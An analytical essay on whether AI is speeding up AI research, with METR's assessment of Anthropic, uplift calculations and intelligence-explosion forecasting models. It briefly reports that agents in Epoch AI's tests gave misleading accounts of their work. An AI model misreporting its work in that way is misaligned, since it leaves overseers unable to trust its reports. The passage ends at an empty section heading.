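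If AI systems could judge research reliably, developers could use those judgements as rewards to train models to do better research. The AI reviewers' criticisms make this look possible, but both papers they rejected were bad, so the experiment could not show whether they would recognise a good one. A reviewer that rejects every paper would have done equally well, and would be useless for training.

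Anthropic has some evidence that judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic chose only moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between models is more informative, though Claude was the judge.

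The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a more practical example, in which Sol did the post-training from a fairly loose prompt. OpenAI has said this saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training a smaller model is real research, but people have done it many times and can measure the result on benchmarks. This makes it closer to Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, which also had a measurable goal, than to the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

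Laboratories may not need much originality, though. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI systems without good research taste could still speed up much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores.

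### How an acceleration could stay narrow

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks used in AI research, from the broad capabilities that most economically valuable work requires. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that produce better algorithms, so AI systems could get rapidly better at improving AI while their usefulness in law, management or laboratory science rose much more slowly. An index weighted towards programming and mathematics would then show explosive growth even though the rest of the economy had changed little.

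The self-improvement loop could also be too narrow to keep going. AI systems might become very good at optimising code and training settings but remain poor at finding new architectures or kinds of data. Progress would then speed up until the easy optimisations ran out, and after that it would depend on how fast people supplied new directions. This is the "growth spurt" pattern applied to research skills, with human judgement limiting the pace.

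A simple calculation shows how much that part could matter. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. Suppose it is 5 percent, and AI does the other 95 percent s times as fast as people do. Each project then takes

0.05 + 0.95 ÷ s

of the human time it took before. With s at 10, researchers can complete 6.9 times as many projects. Even if AI did its share instantly, they could complete only 20 times as many. If AI then took over half of the direction-setting, the limit would double to 40. Once AI has automated most of the execution, modest gains in judgement could therefore be worth more than large gains in coding speed.

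The need to check agents' work imposes a similar limit. Epoch AI's researchers had to examine every result because the models' accounts were misleading. If a person needs one day to check work that would have taken them ten days to do, agents can raise that person's output at most tenfold, however many run at once.

### The labour term in the forecasts

The formulas for acceleration on fixed hardware usually make research effort proportional to the number of AI researchers the chips can run. This overstates the research effort of today's models, because extra copies add a lot of labour for coding and running experiments but much less for deciding what to investigate or when to abandon it. A forecaster could model these two kinds of labour as complements, with the second still coming mainly from people. A fixed number of people would then cap research effort, just as a fixed amount of experimental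 compute can.

Time horizons cannot simply replace the labour term either. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is 4.2 doublings above 27 hours. At METR's rate, models would reach a 500-hour horizon in about 15 months. But that horizon would be measured on tasks with checkable answers, and models would still fail half the tasks of that length. The curve also doesn't measure how many human researchers such a model could replace.

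The research tests that AI systems failed measured agents working alone on whole projects. Laboratories use agents under the direction of people who can choose the question, notice a dead end and discard a bad result, so the failures do not show that AI adds little to research today. The tests are mainly evidence about when AI could take over the whole process, and they provide almost no evidence about r, the returns to software research. Models are also changing fast enough for results to become outdated within months. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

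In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson takes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought. A moderate rise in capability had produced a larger increase in useful research labour than he expected. He raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion by less, because a shortage of compute for experiments, or of improvements that work without larger training runs, could still limit progress even if AI labour is plentiful.

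## Has AI already made AI progress faster?

The METR assessment that changed Davidson's mind is the most detailed outside measurement of how much AI has sped up AI development. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

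### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

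The main measurement that METR could publish is the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

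At 1.9 times the earlier speed, one year brings almost two years' worth of progress, while a speed of 1.1 times is hardly a change. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with other developers misleading.

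The unreleased models make a large difference. Anthropic's frontier had risen by about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came in 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, but the next public model, the less capable Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could still be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

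METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls its 80 percent guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

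METR also found that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

The doubling could be wrong in several ways. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Well-specified tasks are ones that a program or a language model can grade, and abilities that are harder to grade may not have sped up as much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR's staff did not all agree. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job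 offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, uses it to define dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

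Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets the METR assessment to mean that the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a more detailed private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic wrote that it might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall, though it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private version's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

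METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. "Roughly two" would have been more informative to readers of the public version than "less than two", because the uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a true value of 1.97 from one slightly above 2.

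### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, uplift must be far more than twofold, because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

Her first step separates software from training compute, since AI has so far sped up only the software side. If software supplied a share s of the earlier growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, then

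overall speed-up = s × software speed-up + (1 − s)

For the overall pace to double, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds, and 3 times as fast if s is one-half. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

Cotra then separates labour from experimental compute, assuming that they matter about equally and that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute has only kept to its old trend, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

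Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. When progress speeds up, research gets harder faster than the same growth can offset, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that the required uplift after several months of faster progress is about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

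The growth equation shows how much the last step could matter. Suppose r is 1, λ is 1, and efficiency would normally grow 3-fold a year. After three months at 2.5 times the normal pace, efficiency would be about 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and further progress would take 1.5 times as much research effort. If labour and compute are weighted equally and compute stays on trend, the required labour would rise by a factor of about 2.3, from 6 to 14. A higher r would reduce the effect, and a longer period of fast progress would increase it.

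Cotra's tenfold figure describes a researcher who does ten days of work each calendar day, in everything from reading to running meetings. Such a researcher would get much more done than ten ordinary colleagues, because they would duplicate effort, have to coordinate, and be unable to work in parallel on steps that depend on each other. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

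Small changes in the measured acceleration greatly change the inferred uplift. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4, the same formulas imply an uplift of only about 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Over METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, they imply anything from about 2 to 25. If labour and compute are complements, as some economic estimates suggest, the required uplift is higher. The figure of 10 comes from the estimate that progress has doubled, so it is not additional evidence for the doubling. The staff's report of 12 is separate but weak evidence.

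### Who paid for the extra experiments?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to raise it above that trend. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have about three times as many ideas to test, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for research.

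Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Both inputs are measured relative to their earlier trends, so an experimental compute value of 2 means twice what the company would have had if growth had continued as before. If software progress has become 2.5 times as fast and compute is on trend, labour must be 5.3 times its trend, since 5.3^0.55 ≈ 2.5. If compute is twice its trend, labour only needs to be 3 times its trend. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour.

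| Exponent on labour | Labour needed with compute on trend | Labour needed with compute at twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 4.2 |

Suppose that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to AI's uplift. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour would then account for 55 percent of their combined effect and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli splits the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in the same ratio, giving 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to compute. The remaining 20 percent still goes to the other causes METR allowed for. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.4 times the old pace, compared with 1.8 times under METR's attribution.

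METR's interviews give this some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one Anthropic researcher said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said that code no longer held the work back, but ideas and compute did. METR expected no significant shortage of experimental compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can allocate more of it.

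The weakest assumption is that additional research compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy it or take it from training and paying customers, and either could quickly become expensive. Tadepalli calculates that rising costs would bring AI's share to 80 percent only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of the amount used. The share could also reach 80 percent if Anthropic had moved its chips so slowly that it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because leading companies pay constant attention to how they allocate compute.

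METR's figure would also hold if the exponent on labour were about 0.9. Tadepalli replies that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, when they would be expected to spend more if labour mattered nine times as much as compute. This reply assumes that companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. The company has not published how much experimental compute it used before and after October 2025. Its total spending on compute has risen enormously, but that includes compute for training and for serving customers. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli did not, and Anthropic may have redacted good grounds for METR's 80 percent figure.

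The two attributions also partly answer different questions. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could fairly credit AI with the whole effect, since Anthropic would not have bought that compute otherwise. But a laboratory with fixed hardware could not have bought more. To predict what software can do on a fixed stock of chips, AI's contribution has to exclude the effect of the additional compute. Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide for that prediction, although it also comes from a company whose chip supply was still growing.

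### Eight times as much code

Several other measurements suggest that AI has made researchers more productive, but all of them are less direct measures of the pace of AI progress than the AECI.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per person per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's figures are unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public.

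Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. In his simplest model,

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The uplift changes little if coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers would now spend only about 17 percent of their time on code, so AI must have made them 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times as much, and the uplift is 2.75. If they are close substitutes, researchers would spend 95 percent of their time coding and would need to be only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07.

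The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It falls further if AI writes more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 lowers the uplift to around 2.

Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching a long-running job. A person might make that page 20 times as fast with AI and still gain very little from it. Kwa estimates the uplift at about 2.5-fold and says that others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, if compute stayed on trend.

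This is well short of a doubling, but it applies to the spring and counts only help with coding. The timing of the increase may be more informative than its size. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa thinks wordier code cannot explain most of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when it began.

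### Asking the researchers

Surveys can cover work other than coding, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026 and reported a median 4-fold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker if people chose many of those tasks because AI made them easy.

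Greenblatt guessed at the time that AI was equivalent to making employees work 1.55 times as fast. By his formula, this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, while a true 4-fold increase in employees' speed would make it 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic had also said that doubling the speed of overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold, but the formula gives 5.3-fold. Anthropic's staff were apparently not estimating the quantity in the formula when they answered "4".

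In METR's (2026) survey of technical staff, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. The upward trend is probably more trustworthy than the numbers. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

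Anthropic has used staff surveys both to show that productivity was high and to argue that risk was low. Its February 2026 risk report cited one survey as evidence that Claude was not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

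Experiments can measure speed-ups without relying on self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave people eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could look more productive by choosing easier or less useful work.

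The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not measure the total gain over working without AI. It also uses a single optimisation problem with an automatic score, the kind of task models do best. But it does show that a newer model can substantially increase what people achieve, even when they already have a good one.

### Compute for coding agents, and discoveries outside the laboratories

OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which shows how quickly a laboratory can change the way it works. OpenAI could have used that compute to run experiments, so it presumably expected the agents to be worth at least as much. But the figure measures the compute agents used, so it doesn't show how much useful research they did. The share would also have risen if agents were doing more low-value work. And a rise from 0.1 to 10 percent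 would have a very different effect on research than a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent, though both are 100-fold.

Published discoveries are a more direct measure of output. In an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Anyone can check these records, and they don't depend on a company's internal benchmarks. But they may not reflect progress inside laboratories, which keep their best training methods secret. The number of discoveries can also rise because more people are looking for them, or because developers point their models at famous problems for publicity.

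### What the compute trend missed

In October 2025, a forecaster who knew exactly how much training compute Anthropic would use over the following year, and who extrapolated from past software progress, would have predicted roughly the old pace of progress. If METR is right, actual progress was about twice as fast. Anthropic's compute growth did not speed up enough to explain the difference.

Predicting the change would have required forecasting how much useful work AI would do for researchers and how much compute they would have for experiments. Greenblatt considered both and, according to Mowshowitz, still expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. If Tadepalli is right, the compute that mattered was experimental compute, which laboratories rarely disclose. The public trends mostly describe chips and finished training runs.

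A year of faster progress is also consistent with very different futures. Suppose the old pace was one unit of progress a year, and Anthropic made 1.9 units in the year from October 2025. If the extra 0.9 came from a one-time jump, the next year will bring 1 unit. If the pace rose to 1.9 and stayed there, the next year will bring another 1.9. If the pace rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year and keeps rising at the same rate, the next year will bring 3.7.

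Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several such shapes to the data, including a straight line, a line with a break, a quadratic curve and an exponential curve. With many years of data, we can tell these shapes apart. But over a single year, with a few models and noisy scores, a line with a break can look almost the same as the start of an exponential curve. The internal models make a one-time jump less likely, but they cannot show whether the pace has settled or is still rising.

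Anthropic's experience may not carry over to other developers either, because it was unusually early in having Claude write most of its code. Others may be getting less from their agents or may have started later. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in February 2026, but more compute and recovery from earlier difficulties could explain much of that.

AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress noticeably on tasks that a computer can score. But the evidence is of little use for estimating r, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much research effort rose or how much harder the next improvements became. The acceleration could fade if doubling the pace took a 5-fold rise in effort and keeping that pace requires another rise, but it could continue if a small further gain in capability brings another large increase in uplift.

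Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic has released a first snapshot and plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. METR and Tadepalli differ, at 80 percent and 44 percent, and to settle that disagreement the compute figures would have to separate experiments from training and inference and cover the period before October 2025.

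## What do the forecasting models predict, and why do they disagree?

Forecasters can't tell from one company's fast year where the acceleration will lead, so they also model the feedback loop directly. Three recent models seem to contradict each other. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in a 2025 model for Forethought, find that a software intelligence explosion would probably produce more than three years of AI progress in a single year. Cunningham and colleagues find that today's feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, the conditions for an acceleration hold about half the time.

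All three results depend on the strength of the loop. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, the better AI contributes more to research, which can raise efficiency further. If this further rise is more than 1 percent, progress accelerates without outside help. If it is less, each round adds less than the one before.

| Model | Period it describes | Strength of the loop | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
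| Davidson and Houlden | After AI takes over all AI research | 1.2 at the start (0.4–3.6) | About a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Early 2025 to mid-2026 | About 0.6 | No self-sustaining acceleration yet |
| Tadepalli | The long run, as AI takes over a growing share of research tasks | 1.07 (0.44–2.21) | Conditions for acceleration hold in 49% of simulations |

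The models describe different periods. The self-improvement loop could be weak today and become strong later, as AI takes over more of the research.

### After AI takes over the research

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while compute stays fixed. They run the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random each time, and record how much progress follows.

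| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for adding researchers in parallel (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because experiments still need compute and researchers duplicate each other's work. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, thinking 30 times as fast makes research 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total of 15. A survey of five AI researchers suggested about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8 because weaker AI systems may have found many of the easy improvements by then.

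Their value of r starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better training also makes the AI researchers smarter, and because the original estimate leaves out post-training. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits. Several of these steps are guesses, and the two corrections for fixed hardware together cut the value by more than half.

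In the simulation, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With the median inputs, each doubling is only about 3 percent shorter than the one before. The model also lowers r by an equal amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limits of software efficiency. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after a sixth of these doublings, when efficiency has risen about 70-fold, and progress then begins to slow.

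| Amount of progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth here means a year of AI progress at the recent pace, from compute and software combined. Three years' worth is about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were also three years apart. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027.

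Feedback changes the model's one-year probabilities surprisingly little. The model assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so making three years' worth of overall progress through software alone takes six years of normal software progress. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, it would have to be at least 6, which has a 60 percent chance under the range the model uses. Ten years' worth would take a speed-up of 20, which has a 17 percent chance. Both figures almost match the simulation, because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or reach the limits.

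Feedback matters more over shorter periods. An initial jump alone would give a 21 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, about half the simulated figure, and no chance of ten years' progress in that time. The headline result of 60 percent therefore depends mostly on how much a sudden abundance of AI labour would speed up research, and less on whether r is above 1.

An eightfold speed-up would also cut the time software takes to double from an assumed three months to 11 days, much less than a training run takes. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held in a version where the company uses some of its progress to shorten training runs, and in another where AI takes over research gradually. All versions assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks.

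### How far could software improve?

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while the person grows up and learns a profession, and they assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. They allow for anything from a 100-fold to a millionfold improvement.

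Human learning is not the limit either, so they list ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person can take in | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better-quality material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining and extending the best traits of different people | 3–10 |
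| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Faster and fuller communication between AI systems | 3–10 |

The low values multiply to about 7,000 and the high values to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

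The gain from more data is the largest and one of the most doubtful. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of information in 30 years, counting one per second. Under the Chinchilla rule for language models, it would need about 20 pieces per connection. If brains followed that rule, a model with fewer connections and more data could use far less computation to match a brain, but nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

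Even the low end of the final range, a millionfold, is well above the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Much of that earlier gain depended on growing compute. Davidson and Houlden themselves call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty.

Compute figures could narrow one of the estimates behind this range. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If an AI trained with that much compute could automate AI research, its training would be only 100 times less efficient than human learning, and the range would fall to 4 to 14 factors of ten. The share of simulations in which an explosion has room for ten years' worth of progress would then drop from 60 percent to 40 percent. The other estimates in the table concern algorithms that nobody has invented, so records of past compute use are little help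 in narrowing them.

### Measuring today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now. They multiply three numbers:

strength of the loop = r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained as efficiency grows)

They set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last number is 6.5 because multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the capability index, the same slope as 15 points for each tenfold increase. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

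They estimate that the actual effect is 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. This means a 10 percent rise in efficiency would improve AI enough to support a further rise of between 5 and 6 percent.

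This estimate is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure overstates the gain, and labour is only one input to research. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in labour makes software research only 2.1 times as productive, which would lower the loop's strength to about 0.3.

But an average over 16 points could also obscure a recent increase. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 10 points and 4 times as productive after all 16. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but over the last 6 points it would be about 16 percent, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for instance, helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

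They also suggest estimating the effect from spending. Older data imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the rise in research effort per point. To reach the 15 percent threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the higher figure is right, and all of it if the lower one is. No laboratory publishes this share.

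The result is just as sensitive to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the strength of the loop would be 1.2. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, as estimated for small-scale pretraining, the strength would be 0.2.

A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If a laboratory's staff and experimental compute keep growing as before, a loop of strength x eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1 ÷ (1 − x). Efficiency would grow twice as fast with a loop of 0.5, and 2.5 times as fast with a loop of 0.6. A doubling of the pace, such as the one METR estimated at Anthropic, therefore doesn't prove that the process could sustain itself. With a software loop of 0.6, progress could not accelerate on fixed hardware, but it could if the additional feedback from revenue to chip purchases were strong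 enough.

### More tasks and cheaper labour

Tadepalli splits AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Both have to improve quickly, since neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improved, more and more AI copies would be idle while people finished the tasks that AI cannot do. If only capability improved, the laboratory would have to spread the same compute over more tasks.

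The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research inputs about 2.4-fold. These are logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which give a return of 1.07.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so he estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Going by the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The return on capability is

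(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.31 describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer, 0.46 is the share of horizon growth that comes from software, 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon, and 0.39 reflects how poorly one research task substitutes for another. With unrounded inputs, the result is 3.45.

This leaves a wide margin. With the other inputs unchanged, the return on capability would reach 1 even if horizons doubled only every 15 months, and the growth rate of 1.93 means they double about every 4.3 months. But METR's tasks are easier to specify and check than much real research, so AI may be taking over research work more slowly than the horizons suggest.

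Tadepalli then varied all six inputs in 200,000 simulations.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Both conditions were met in 49 percent of simulations when the inputs varied over ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

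Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, and the other five inputs together account for 24 percent. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

His model leaves out training and experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop an acceleration that AI labour could otherwise sustain. The omission also affects his estimate of the return on efficiency, because he measures the growth of research inputs by staff numbers alone. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research inputs at OpenAI, which includes compute, grew at a rate of 1.15. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives a return of 0.8, which is below the threshold.

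Another omission has the opposite effect. If AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on an existing task. Forecasters who expect an explosion often base their forecasts on AI having this kind of superhuman judgement.

### How long each round takes

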